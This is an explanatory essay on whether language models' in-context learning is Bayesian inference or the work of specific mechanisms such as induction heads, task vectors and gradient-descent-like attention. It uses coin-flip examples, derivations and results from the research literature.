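# In-Context Learning: Bayesian Inference or Specific Learned Mechanisms?

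## What in-context learning is and what the rival accounts claim

In-context learning is a language model's improvement at a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights (the numbers set during training). *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) gives the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a model continues with "Yellow". The two complete pairs are the only indication that the model should give the typical colour of a new food. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) traces the first systematic demonstration of this ability to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI presented in 2020.

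GPT-3 can learn in context even though it was trained only to predict the next piece of ordinary text. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) point out in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that a string of unrelated solved examples looks quite unlike such text. An explanation of in-context learning has to state the rule that leads from prompt to prediction, including how much each further example changes the prediction, and identify the steps inside the network that carry out the rule. Much of the dispute over whether in-context learning is Bayesian comes from mistaking a statement of the rule for a description of the steps.

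*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses the term more broadly, for any fall in prediction error as a text goes on, and measures it by comparing the error at the 500th token with the error at the 50th. This definition covers remembering a character's name as well as learning a task from examples. A mechanism could explain most of the broad effect but little of the narrow one, so it matters which one a claim is about.

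### Bayesian prediction with a coin

Suppose a coin has an unknown probability θ of landing heads. Before any toss, a Bayesian statistician assigns probabilities to the possible values of θ. This distribution is the prior, and a uniform prior gives equal weight to every value from 0 to 1. Four tosses then give three heads and one tail. The likelihood is the probability of those tosses given θ, which is θ³(1 − θ) for any particular order. Multiplying the uniform prior by the likelihood and rescaling the total to 1 gives the posterior, 20θ³(1 − θ), which peaks at θ = 3/4.

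To forecast the next toss, the statistician averages the chance of heads across all values of θ, using the posterior as weights. The result is 4/6. This is called a posterior predictive, a forecast of the next observation that averages over hypotheses, each weighted by its probability given the data so far. For h heads in n tosses, the formula is (1 + h)/(2 + n). *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) uses it as a yardstick for language models' forecasts of coin flips. The forecast differs from the raw frequency of 3/4 because the uniform prior acts like one extra head and one extra tail. This effect fades with more tosses, so 300 heads in 400 tosses give 301/402, or about 0.749.

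The forecast also depends on the prior. Suppose the statistician knows that the coin came from a bag in which half the coins are fair and half land heads 75% of the time. Three heads in four tosses raise the probability of a biased coin to 63%, and the forecast becomes 0.657, within a percentage point of the uniform prior's 4/6. After ten heads in a row, the uniform prior gives 11/12, about 0.92, while the bag prior can never give more than 0.75, because no coin in the bag lands heads more often than that. "The Bayesian answer" therefore means little until the prior and the likelihood are stated. Researchers can then use the exact posterior predictive as a Bayesian reference for a model's predictions.

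### The parts of a transformer that matter

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. During training, an optimiser adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The weights don't change after training, so any learning in context must occur in the activations, which are the temporary values the network computes during a forward pass (a single run over a prompt).

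The network keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, at each position in the text, and each layer adds its output to that vector. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) writes the vector after a layer as the sum of the vector before it, the output of a multilayer perceptron (a small network that works on each position separately), and one term for each attention head in the layer. Attention heads copy information from earlier positions to the current one, weighted by relevance. They are the only route between positions, so any information from "Lime → Green" that reaches the final arrow in the food prompt has passed through some head. Because the contributions add up, a researcher can remove one head's term, or replace it with the same head's term from another run, and see how the prediction changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez,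 Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a set of such components, with the connections between them, that jointly contribute to a behaviour.

### Four accounts

The related-work section of *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?* (2026) still lists Bayesian, gradient-descent and induction-head accounts of in-context learning. The fourth account comes from work on task vectors.

In the Bayesian account, Xie and colleagues suppose that every training document has a hidden theme, which they call a concept. A short biography, for instance, tends to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict well in the middle of a document, a model must infer the document's concept from the preceding text. A prompt that lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian, then breaks off after "Marie Curie was", requires the same inference. The prediction is then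 a posterior predictive with concepts in place of coin biases. As examples accumulate, the posterior concentrates on one concept, in effect selecting it. The argument assumes that the model has fitted the distribution of its training text exactly and derives what its outputs must then be, without describing attention heads.

Olsson and colleagues propose to explain in-context learning through induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes the token that followed it, so after A B … A, the model is more likely to output B. This takes two heads in different layers. The earlier head records at each position which token came just before it, and the later head uses that record to find positions whose preceding token matches the current one. Taken literally, this rule would get the food prompt wrong, because "Red" and "Green" followed the earlier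 arrows. But they hypothesize that the same or similar circuits also match tokens that only resemble each other, and that these circuits implement most in-context learning in large models. They call their evidence for this preliminary and indirect. They use the broad definition of in-context learning, in which the model's error falls over the course of a text.

Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, measures an error and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces it. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) hypothesise that a trained transformer does something equivalent during the forward pass. The pairs in the prompt serve as training data for a small implicit model, and the attention layers change the activations just as gradient descent steps would change that model's predictions. The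 transformer then answers the query as if it had fitted a model to the examples and applied it. The hypothesis covers transformers in general, but the researchers studied simplified networks and expect their findings to explain only a limited part of a complex process. *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (2022) applies the idea to off-the-shelf GPT models and natural-language tasks.

On the retrieval account, the examples mostly identify a task that the model can already do. Hendel and colleagues describe earlier layers that compress the examples into a single "task vector", which does not depend on the query, and later layers that apply the rule it encodes without going back to the examples. Todd and colleagues describe a similar "function vector" and compare it to a reference to a function in a program, because it triggers a procedure elsewhere in the network rather than performing the task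 itself. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) explains that function vectors are extracted from a small set of causally important attention heads, while task vectors are taken directly from the residual stream. In both cases, the weights already store knowledge such as what colour corn is, and the prompt only has to retrieve it. Xie and colleagues' idea of selecting a concept is similar, which suggests that the four accounts are not mutually exclusive.

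### What the word "Bayesian" can claim

Someone who calls a language model Bayesian may mean any of three things, and they need different evidence.

The matching claim is that the model's outputs are close to a Bayesian reference. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) ask only whether the model's forecasts behave as Bayesian forecasts would, and state that they do not claim language models are explicitly Bayesian. A matching claim always depends on the prior used for the reference. After three heads in four tosses, the uniform prior and the bag prior give forecasts too close for a rough match to favour either.

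The coherence claim is that the predictions obey the constraints that Bayesian prediction imposes, and it does not require anyone to name the right prior. One constraint is exchangeability, the property that reordering the observations leaves their joint probability unchanged. Under the uniform prior, three heads followed by a tail has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5, which is 1/20. A tail followed by three heads has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5, which is also 1/20. This constraint applies only when the order of observations doesn't matter under each hypothesis, as with fixed coin biases. A Bayesian who suspected that the coin was wearing down would be right to consider which tosses came last. Another constraint is the martingale property, which means that, given the data so far, every future observation has the same predictive distribution. After the four tosses, the predicted probability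 of heads is 4/6. Another head would change it to 5/7 and another tail to 4/7. The average of those two values, weighted by 4/6 and 2/6, is 4/6, so making up an unseen toss does not change the prediction on average.

The computation claim is that the model internally represents a posterior, updates it with evidence and uses it to predict. This is a much stronger claim, as three small programs show.

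- One program stores a probability for each of a thousand possible biases. After every toss it multiplies each probability by the likelihood, rescales the lot and averages.
- Another keeps two counters, for heads and for tails, and outputs (1 + h)/(2 + n).
- A program of a different sort keeps only its latest forecast and the number of tosses n. It starts at one half, and after each toss it moves the forecast toward the outcome by a fraction 1/(n + 3) of the error, where n is the number of tosses before that one. From 4/6, a further head closes a seventh of the remaining gap and gives 5/7.

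Their forecasts agree on every sequence of tosses, apart from a small rounding error in the thousand-value version. The counting program satisfies the matching claim exactly, and also satisfies the coherence claim, without storing any distribution over biases. More tosses would not help an observer who sees only forecasts tell the two programs apart. Samanta and colleagues run into the same limit when they test language models. The probability of heads on the next flip is one number, the mean of the posterior, and nobody can recover the rest of the posterior from it. Ordinary training does not supply the missing part either. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that in-context learning, as usually defined, works with the posterior predictive directly, and so offers no separate prior that a user could adjust.

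Three heads and one tail, together with the uniform prior, determine the posterior curve 20θ³(1 − θ), so a defender of the computation claim might reply that the counter represents the posterior in compressed form. Statisticians call a summary that keeps everything relevant to prediction a predictive sufficient statistic, and Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) note in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that for some data the posterior itself can serve as one. But the counting program has no step that treats the counts as a distribution. Under the posterior, the chance that the bias exceeds 0.9 is about 8%, and the program cannot compute that figure or act on it. Finding that a network's activations encode the counts would therefore leave the computation claim open, unless someone also showed that the network uses them as a posterior.

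Outputs can still rule out some accounts. Suppose the error-correcting program always moves its forecast by a fifth of the error instead of by a shrinking fraction. Its forecast is then 0.60 after three heads followed by a tail, and 0.69 after a tail followed by three heads. Both figures are fairly close to 4/6, but the rule gives more weight to recent tosses and so violates exchangeability. It keeps the martingale property, because under its own forecasts the next error averages zero. A model can therefore pass one coherence test and fail another, and closely matching a reference doesn't guarantee that it passes either.

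### Why a Bayesian account and a circuit account can both be true

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 describing information-processing systems at three levels. The computational level covers the problem the system solves and its ideal solution. The algorithmic level covers the representations and procedures that reach or approximate that solution, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those procedures. Ku and colleagues apply these levels to language models and repeat Marr's example of a cash register. Arithmetic explains why the order in which a customer's items are rung up does not affect the total, whether the machine uses gears or chips.

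The coin programs solve one computational problem with three algorithms. Similarly, a model's predictions might follow a posterior predictive while attention heads produce them by finding and counting earlier tokens. Showing that the heads do this would not refute the Bayesian description of the outputs, and a good fit to the outputs would not show that the heads play no role. Ku and colleagues argue that a Bayesian description is useful even for systems that only roughly approximate Bayesian inference, because researchers can use the departures from the ideal to identify what they need to explain at the other levels.

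*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that, without some interpretation of a trained network's activations, the scheme gives only a trivial answer at the algorithmic level, which is that the algorithm is the forward pass. Calling in-context learning Bayesian at the computational level is easier, but it leaves most of the explaining still to do.

### Where the accounts do conflict

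*Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020) recommends Marr's levels partly because they highlight areas of disagreement. Applying them to in-context learning reveals fewer real conflicts between accounts than the usual lists of rivals in the literature suggest.

The computation claim is about algorithms, and it conflicts with any account in which copying or error correction alone produces in-context learning and nothing in the network represents a posterior. The matching claim is compatible with any of the mechanisms, provided that the mechanism's predictions match those of Bayesian inference.

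The strict versions of the retrieval and gradient descent accounts predict different outputs on new tasks. If examples can only select among tasks stored during training, the language model should fail on any other task, however many examples the prompt contains. A procedure that fits a model to the examples should succeed if the task is of a kind it can fit. Both accounts can be Bayesian, with different priors. Strict retrieval behaves like the bag prior, with its ceiling of 0.75 after any number of heads, and fitting behaves more like the uniform prior.

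A disagreement about how information moves through the network is harder to detect from the model's outputs. In Hendel and colleagues' account, the late layers use a compressed "task vector" and no longer draw on the examples directly. Fuzzy induction heads compare the query with the individual examples and copy from those that resemble it. Both mechanisms can produce the same answer to the same prompt. A model could also use them on different tasks, or use induction heads to help build its task vector.

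The boldest of these claims is that induction heads implement most in-context learning. Another mechanism could also implement most of it only if the two overlap, which they may well do. Von Oswald and colleagues present gradient descent as significantly different from copying by induction heads, but in the same paper they suggest that induction heads could be a special case of it. If so, the two accounts describe the same circuit, one more generally than the other, and they conflict only over behaviour that gradient steps can produce and copying cannot.

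## Why next-token training should produce posterior predictions

A language model's training objective rewards only a high probability for the token that came next. If the training text comes from a mixture of tasks, the predictor that scores best on this objective is Bayesian, even though the objective includes no prior or posterior. The proof takes a few lines, and much of the theoretical work on in-context learning as Bayesian inference relies on some version of it.

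### The derivation

Suppose each training sequence is generated by drawing a task θ from a prior p(θ) and then sampling tokens from that task. The network receives the tokens but not θ. Given a context c, the tokens so far, it assigns each possible next token x a probability q(x | c). The log loss is −log q(x | c) for the token x that actually follows. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is in bits, so a token assigned a probability of 1/4 has a loss of 2 bits.

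Now collect all the sequences that begin with the same context c. Their next tokens differ, partly because different tasks produced them, so the distribution of the next token is an average over tasks:

p(x | c) = Σ_θ p(x | c, θ) p(θ | c)

The weight p(θ | c) is the share of these sequences that came from task θ. This is the posterior probability of θ given c, so p(x | c) is the posterior predictive.

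The network's expected loss on this context is −Σ_x p(x | c) log q(x | c). Adding and subtracting Σ_x p(x | c) log p(x | c) splits it in two:

expected loss = −Σ_x p(x | c) log p(x | c) + Σ_x p(x | c) log [p(x | c) / q(x | c)]

The first term is the entropy of the next token, the uncertainty that remains even for the best possible predictor, and it does not depend on the network. The second term is the KL divergence, which measures how much q differs from p by the extra bits needed when predicting with q instead of p. It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. The full training loss averages over contexts, weighted by how often each occurs, so it is minimized only when the network outputs the posterior predictive on every context that occurs.

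With the bag of fair and biased coins, the posterior predictive probability of heads after three heads and a tail is 0.657, and the entropy of the next toss is 0.928 bits. A network that predicts the raw frequency of 0.75 has an expected loss of 0.959 bits, which is 0.031 bits above that entropy.

The derivation does not involve layers, attention heads or gradient steps, so it holds for a lookup table as well as for a transformer. Programs that make the same forecasts have the same loss, so the objective does not distinguish a program that stores a thousand probabilities from one that counts heads and tails. The argument therefore supports, at most, the matching claim.

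Squared error splits in a similar way, with the posterior mean as the best prediction. Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, divide an in-context learner's error into a "Bayes gap" (the network's distance from the posterior mean) and a posterior variance that no network can remove. They also prove that when the training data mix several families of tasks, uncertainty about which family a prompt belongs to shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, leaving the difficulty of learning the particular task.

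### Using the derivation as a recipe

The cleanest test of the argument is to choose a prior, train a network on samples from it and compare the outputs with the exact answer. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) used this approach to build a statistical method called prior-data fitted networks (PFNs). To make each artificial training dataset, a program draws a function from the prior, generates input-output pairs from it and hides some of the outputs. The network learns to predict the hidden outputs from the rest of the dataset. After training, it takes a real dataset as its prompt and returns a predictive distribution in one forward pass. The paper proves that the training loss equals the expected KL divergence from the posterior predictive plus a constant, so the optimum reproduces the posterior predictive if some setting of the weights can express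 it exactly.

They tested this first on Gaussian processes, which are priors over functions and have an exact formula for the posterior predictive. The PFN's means and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones, and its loss came closer to the optimum with more training datasets. When the smoothness and scale of the functions were also unknown, no exact formula existed, but the PFN reached a lower loss than two standard approximations and ran more than 200 times faster than either.

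These results are strong evidence for the matching claim in purpose-built networks. They transfer only partly to language models, which lack a guarantee that Müller and colleagues built into their transformer. They removed its positional information, so the order of the examples cannot affect its forecasts. The results also leave the computation claim open. The researchers describe their method as modelling the predictive distribution "without ever instantiating the posterior", but the activations might still encode one.

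Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?*, trained transformers to output samples from the posterior over a statistical model's hidden parameters. The samples were similar in quality to those from standard methods. Next-token training, by contrast, requires only predictions.

In *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026) show that a quite different mechanism can produce the same outputs. They construct weights that make successive attention layers run a gradient-descent procedure, which converges to the mean and variance of a Gaussian process's posterior predictive. The error falls exponentially with the number of layers. The construction proves that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't show whether training finds them.

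### When prompts do not look like documents

Unlike a PFN's prompts, a language model's prompts often differ in form from its training data. Xie and colleagues set out to show that Bayesian prediction can work despite this mismatch. In their theory, each pretraining document comes from a hidden Markov model, a generator that moves between unobserved states with fixed probabilities and emits a token from each. The document's concept sets the transition probabilities, and the pretraining distribution is a mixture over concepts. A prompt consists of independent examples from one concept, separated by a delimiter such as a line break. The jumps between examples are improbable under the pretraining distribution, because biographies seldom go from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi".

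The proof tracks the weight of each wrong concept relative to the right one. After n examples, this weight is the prior ratio multiplied by exp(n·r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If r converges to a negative value, the weight shrinks exponentially as n grows. If each example halves it, ten examples reduce it about a thousandfold.

The joins complicate this, since an unnatural transition might happen to favour a wrong concept. Xie and colleagues therefore require that, for every wrong concept, the evidence within an example exceed the most that a join can mislead:

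Σ_j KL_j(right ‖ wrong) > ε_start + ε_delim

The sum runs over the tokens of one example, and each term is the average evidence from that token for the right concept over the wrong one. The two error terms bound the error introduced at the start of an example and at the delimiter. Longer examples increase the sum but not the error terms, so they make the condition easier to meet. When it holds, the model's most likely answer converges on the correct one as the number of examples grows. If two concepts are too similar to meet the condition, confusing them causes less error because their predictions are similar too, and the error bound still falls as examples get longer.

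The theorem concerns only the top answer, so the other probabilities could be wrong without contradicting it. It assumes that the model fits the pretraining distribution exactly and that the prompt's concept is among those in the training data.

To see whether trained networks behave this way, the researchers generated a small artificial dataset called GINC. It has 1,000 documents with about 10 million tokens in total, drawn from a uniform mixture of five concepts. They trained transformers and LSTMs on it and tested them on prompts with up to 64 examples. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads one token at a time and carries information forward in a fixed-size memory, without attention. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in both architectures. The results for a vocabulary of 50 tokens and 64 examples of ten tokens each were:

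| Network | Parameters | Validation loss | In-context accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 29 million | 1.50 | 60.2% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 85 million | 1.33 | 81.2% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 115 million | 1.33 | 84.7% |
| LSTM | 28 million | 1.35 | 95.8% |

The LSTM performed best with the fewest parameters, and LSTMs also beat every transformer at the two larger vocabulary sizes. Xie and colleagues suggest that an LSTM's step-by-step memory resembles a hidden Markov model. LSTMs have no attention heads, and therefore no induction heads, so in-context learning on this data does not require induction heads. Transformers trained on the same documents may still use them, but we can't conclude that they do just because they infer a concept.

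In other experiments, extra examples did not raise accuracy when the training data contained only a single concept. Training on documents with random transitions, which contained every possible pair of neighbouring tokens, did not produce in-context learning either. A transformer trained on the original mixture failed on prompts from five new concepts, as expected if examples can only select among trained concepts. Five concepts is a very small training set, though, and in linear regression the rule a transformer follows changes with the number of training tasks.

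Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. This doesn't rule out Bayesian inference, because the prompt's examples are not independent under the pretraining distribution, so even an exact Bayesian predictor could be sensitive to their order. Accuracy alone can't show how much of the change Bayesian inference would produce. That requires comparing the model's predictions with the exact posterior predictive on the same prompts.

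### Bayesian model averaging and the role of attention

Statisticians also call a posterior predictive over several models Bayesian model averaging. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) prove in *What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?* that a perfectly pretrained language model's predictions equal such an average. Their assumptions are broad enough to include the hidden Markov models of Xie and colleagues. They note that the result is "independent of the network structure" and think this partly explains why LSTMs learned in context on GINC.

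If a model makes posterior predictions, its average loss over t examples exceeds that of a predictor that knew the right concept from the start by at most log(1/p)/t, where p is the concept's prior probability. The bound is therefore higher for rarer concepts. With 1,000 equally likely concepts, the total excess loss is at most about 10 bits, or half a bit per example over 20 examples.

Zhang and colleagues say their result shows that the model "first computes a posterior distribution" and then aggregates over it. Their proposition does not support the claim that the model performs these steps in this order, because it only equates two probability distributions, and any program with the right outputs satisfies it.

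Their analysis of attention comes closer to describing a mechanism. An attention head compares a query vector from the current position with key vectors from earlier positions, and uses the similarities to weight the corresponding value vectors. For a linear model with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, the Bayesian prediction has nearly the same form, but also corrects for the similarity of the keys to one another. The researchers define a variant of attention that includes this correction and so computes the Bayesian mean exactly. They prove that ordinary softmax attention, which lacks the correction, agrees with this variant up to a constant factor as the number of examples goes to infinity. But with unlimited data the prior hardly matters, so agreement in that limit is weak evidence that softmax attention does Bayesian averaging when it has only five examples.

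### Training may stop short of the optimum

A real network never brings the KL term to zero. Zhang and colleagues bound what remains by an approximation error, which falls as the transformer gets deeper, and a generalisation error, which falls as the training data grow. Wakayama and Suzuki derive a bound of the same kind for squared error. With m learned features, N training prompts and p examples per prompt, the Bayes gap is at most of the order of

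m^(−2α/d) + m/(pN) + 1/N

where α measures the smoothness of the target and d the effective dimension of the data. More features improve the approximation but need more data to fit.

Both bounds apply to the network that minimises the training loss over all allowed weights, but an actual optimiser starts from random weights and may reach a worse solution. Wakayama and Suzuki's theorem is also limited to transformers whose attention gives every example equal weight. Such attention cannot implement an induction head, so the "provably" in their title applies to a much narrower class of networks than language models.

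Experiments show how large the shortfall can be. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) reports that a ten-layer transformer approximated the Bayes-optimal predictor in regression, but with more difficulty as the number of dimensions and mixture components grew. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, measured the gap in bits. In one of their tasks, each of 16 labels stands for a pair of hidden coordinates that evolve independently, and the assignment of labels to pairs changes with every sequence. After 1,024 tokens, a Bayesian predictor that models the pairing loses 0.038 bits per token relative to one given all the parameters, while a Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairing loses 0.124 bits. Two-layer transformers lost 0.143 and 0.134 bits in two runs, so they gained nothing from the hidden structure. Eight-layer transformers with more training lost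 only 0.040 bits.

The entropy of these artificial sources is known, so subtracting it from the loss gives the KL divergence. For web text, only the sum of the two can be measured, so a language model's training loss cannot be used to determine how far the model is from the posterior predictive, even on text just like its training data.

### The loss barely constrains unusual prompts

The training loss weights each context by its frequency. Suppose a network trained on the two-coin bag learned the rule for a uniform prior instead of the correct one. After three heads and a tail, this mistake raises the expected loss on the next toss by 0.0003 bits. After ten heads in a row, it raises it by 0.19 bits, because the network gives heads a probability of 0.92 instead of 0.75. But only about 3% of sequences start with ten heads, so this context adds 0.005 bits to the average loss on the eleventh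 toss. A context that never occurs in training adds nothing, whatever the network predicts there.

Because lists of solved examples are rare in ordinary text, Zhang and colleagues assume that no prompt is more than κ times as likely in testing as in pretraining. Their bound on the in-context error multiplies the pretraining error by κ. If a prompt is a million times as common in a benchmark as in the training data, κ is at least a million and the bound is very weak.

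In the GINC table, for example, ranking the networks by their loss on documents does not rank them by in-context accuracy. The LSTM had a slightly worse validation loss than the two larger transformers, 1.35 against 1.33, but its in-context accuracy was at least 11 percentage points higher.

A network may still follow the Bayesian reference well outside its training conditions. Feder and Urbanke trained transformers on sequences built from two independent coordinates, then scrambled the labels so that the coordinates were no longer independent. A Bayesian predictor that still assumes independence can never fully adapt, and they calculated that its permanent loss in one setting would be 2.237 bits per token. After 1,024 tokens, the Bayesian predictor's measured loss was 2.299 bits and the transformer's was 2.309, so the transformer did about as badly as a predictor that wrongly assumed independence.

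On prompts unlike those in training, a model's behaviour depends on its architecture. Kang and colleagues tested PFN-style transformers on prompts with more examples than any used in training. Versions with normalised attention, in which the weights do not grow with the number of examples, remained stable, while unnormalised versions failed. The training loss did not cover prompts this long. The Bayesian argument therefore gives the least guidance on unusual prompts, where the answers produced by different mechanisms can differ most.

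### The unknown prior

Müller and colleagues chose their prior, but a model trained on the web gets its prior from text whose tasks and their frequencies nobody can list. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, point out that language models lack a prespecified statistical model whose assumptions anyone could check. These models may not have a stable prior at all. Feder and Urbanke expect the correspondence with Bayes to fail when the training data are not fresh draws from a stable class of sources.

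Even perfect knowledge of the training distribution would not be enough to identify the hidden tasks. Suppose an urn starts with one red ball and one black ball, and each ball drawn at random is returned with another of the same colour. After h reds in n draws, the chance of drawing red next is (1 + h)/(2 + n). This is also the predicted chance of heads after h heads in n tosses of a coin whose bias has a uniform prior. A network would therefore have the same optimal predictions whichever process it was trained on, even though the coin has a hidden bias and the urn's contents are fully known at every step. Describing the training data as a mixture of tasks is a modelling choice, and other descriptions can fit equally well.

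This freedom makes the Bayesian account hard to refute. If a researcher may choose both the hypotheses and the prior after seeing a model's forecasts, then every forecaster is Bayesian, even the program that always moves its forecast by a fifth of the error. The researcher only needs to adopt a single hypothesis, that each toss lands heads with exactly the probability the program would output, and give it a prior probability of 1. The posterior predictive then equals the program's forecast on every sequence. Economists face the same difficulty when they infer beliefs from behaviour. *Dynamic Choices and Common Learning* (2021) proves that Bayesian updating can produce any beliefs that rationalise a set of observed choices, and concludes that "Bayesian updating itself is not testable".

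Restricting the hypotheses makes the Bayesian claim partly testable. If every hypothesis is a fixed coin bias, a single forecast still proves nothing, because a prior concentrated on a bias of 0.6 gives a forecast of 0.6 after any tosses. But under any prior over fixed biases, seeing a head never lowers the forecast of heads, and the order of past tosses doesn't matter. More generally, Falck and colleagues explain that a theorem of the statistician Bruno de Finetti implies that predictions are exchangeable exactly when some prior over such fixed hypotheses could produce them. Martingale tests of language models use this connection and don't require choosing a particular prior.

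Fixing the prior in advance allows a stricter test of whether transformers make posterior predictions. Feder and Urbanke trained one transformer on coins with a bias of either 0.2 or 0.8, and another on coins with biases drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. They then gave both the same sequences from coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8. Over 256 predictions, the first transformer's loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's, close to the 2.290-bit difference between the corresponding Bayesian predictors. A transformer that ignored its training prior would not have matched the Bayesian result.

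Researchers have to estimate a language model's prior. *AutoElicit* (2024) approximates the internal model behind a language model's in-context predictions, then tests whether the predictions before and after the examples are consistent with Bayesian inference on a given task. A mismatch could mean either that the language model is not updating as a Bayesian would or that the approximation has the wrong prior.

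## Gradient descent in the forward pass, and when it gives the Bayesian answer

Linear regression avoids the problem of the unknown prior, because researchers can choose a prior for which the Bayesian answer is a short formula. The gradient descent account is also most exact for linear regression. Von Oswald and colleagues specified weights that make an attention layer perform one step of gradient descent, then found nearly the same weights in a trained network. That network's predictions were far from Bayesian, but gradient descent can compute the Bayesian answer with more steps and a suitable penalty.

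### One attention layer as one gradient step

A regression prompt contains N pairs (x_i, y_i) that follow a hidden rule y = Wx, and a query x_q with no output. To predict the missing output, a statistician could fit a linear model to the pairs by gradient descent. The loss for a guess W is

L(W) = (1/2N) Σ_i ‖W x_i − y_i‖²

and one step with learning rate η changes the guess by

ΔW = −(η/N) Σ_i (W x_i − y_i) x_iᵀ

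If the first guess is W = 0, the prediction after one step is

ŷ = (η/N) Σ_i y_i (x_i · x_q)

An attention head computes a sum of the same form. Write q for the query vector, and k_i and v_i for the key and value vectors of each example. Standard attention turns the similarities between q and the keys into weights with a softmax, a function that makes them positive and makes them sum to 1. Von Oswald and colleagues leave it out, which gives linear attention:

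output = P Σ_i v_i (k_i · q)

If the keys and the query contain the inputs, the values contain the outputs, and P multiplies by η/N, the head's output is exactly the prediction after one gradient step. The updated regression model exists only implicitly, as a sum over the examples.

The full construction also allows a starting guess W₀ other than zero. Each token holds an input and its output together. The key and query matrices pick out the input, and the value matrix computes the error W₀x_i − y_i. The layer then changes every token as follows:

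(x_j, y_j) → (x_j, y_j − ΔW x_j)

The first layer subtracts from each target the part that its gradient step fits. If W₀ = 0, a second layer can fit what remains, so K layers can take K steps.

### What trained networks learned

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random regression tasks with ten-dimensional inputs and ten noise-free examples per prompt. Its loss equalled that of one gradient step with the best learning rate. After a correction for an arbitrary scale factor, its weights matched the construction, and averaging the trained and constructed weights left the loss unchanged. Matching weights are much stronger evidence about the mechanism than matching outputs. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) gives a theoretical reason to expect this result, proving that a single layer of linear attention can do no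 better than one gradient step in this kind of regression.

The researchers then tested the layer, which had trained on inputs between −1 and 1, on a wider range. Its error rose quickly, as did the error of the gradient step. A learning rate that suits small inputs overshoots on large ones. They also applied the trained layer repeatedly, scaling each update by 0.75, and its error fell in the same way as under repeated gradient descent.

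A Bayesian predictor would have done far better on these tasks. Ten noise-free examples in ten dimensions determine the hidden rule, so the posterior mean makes no error. Direct calculation puts the squared error of the best single gradient step at about half that of a predictor that always outputs zero. The gap comes from the architecture, since training had already found the best predictor that one such layer can implement.

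Deeper networks came much closer. Those with several linear attention layers generally did better than the same number of plain gradient steps, and five layers brought the loss close to zero. Von Oswald and colleagues matched these networks with a variant they call GD++, which multiplies the prompt's inputs by I − γXXᵀ between steps. This shrinks the inputs along the directions in which they vary most, so that one learning rate suits all directions better. The evidence about mechanism is weaker for the five-layer networks, because the simple scale correction was no longer enough for averaging the weights to leave the loss unchanged. The claim therefore relies mostly on similar predictions. Agreement was worse still with softmax attention and the normalisation layers of a standard transformer.

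Text doesn't combine each input and its output in one token. When the researchers put them in separate tokens, a two-layer network learned to match one gradient step, not two. Shortly before the network's error dropped, the first layer's output at each position became sensitive to the neighbouring token. The researchers interpret this as a copying step that joins each input to its output so that the second layer can take the gradient step. The earlier head of an induction circuit does similar copying, so they suggest that induction heads may be a special case of their mechanism.

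### Ridge regression as the posterior mean

Real data are noisy, so a Bayesian has to balance the examples against the prior. Suppose each output is w·x_i plus Gaussian noise with variance σ², and the prior for the weights w is Gaussian with mean zero and variance τ² in every direction. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives

p(w | data) ∝ exp(−‖w‖²/2τ²) × exp(−Σ_i (y_i − w·x_i)²/2σ²)

Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −2σ² turns the search for the most probable w into minimising

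Σ_i (y_i − w·x_i)² + (σ²/τ²) ‖w‖²

This is ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. The expression is quadratic in w, so the posterior is Gaussian and its peak is also its mean. Setting the gradient to zero gives

ŵ = (XᵀX + (σ²/τ²) I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where the rows of X are the inputs. Noisier data or a narrower prior increases the penalty. As the noise vanishes, the solution becomes ordinary least squares, with the smallest weights that fit when there are too few examples to settle the matter. All of this depends on the Gaussian prior. If the prior contains only a finite set of training tasks, for instance, the Bayes-optimal answer is the dMMSE estimator instead.

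*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) tested transformers against this formula. Unlike the simplified networks above, these transformers had softmax attention and multilayer perceptrons. The experiments varied the noise and the prior variance in eight-dimensional regression and compared the transformer's predictions with ridge regression under different penalties. At every setting, the best-fitting penalty was the Bayesian one, σ²/τ². This is good evidence for the matching claim, because an estimator with one fixed penalty would not have adjusted to the changes in noise and prior variance.

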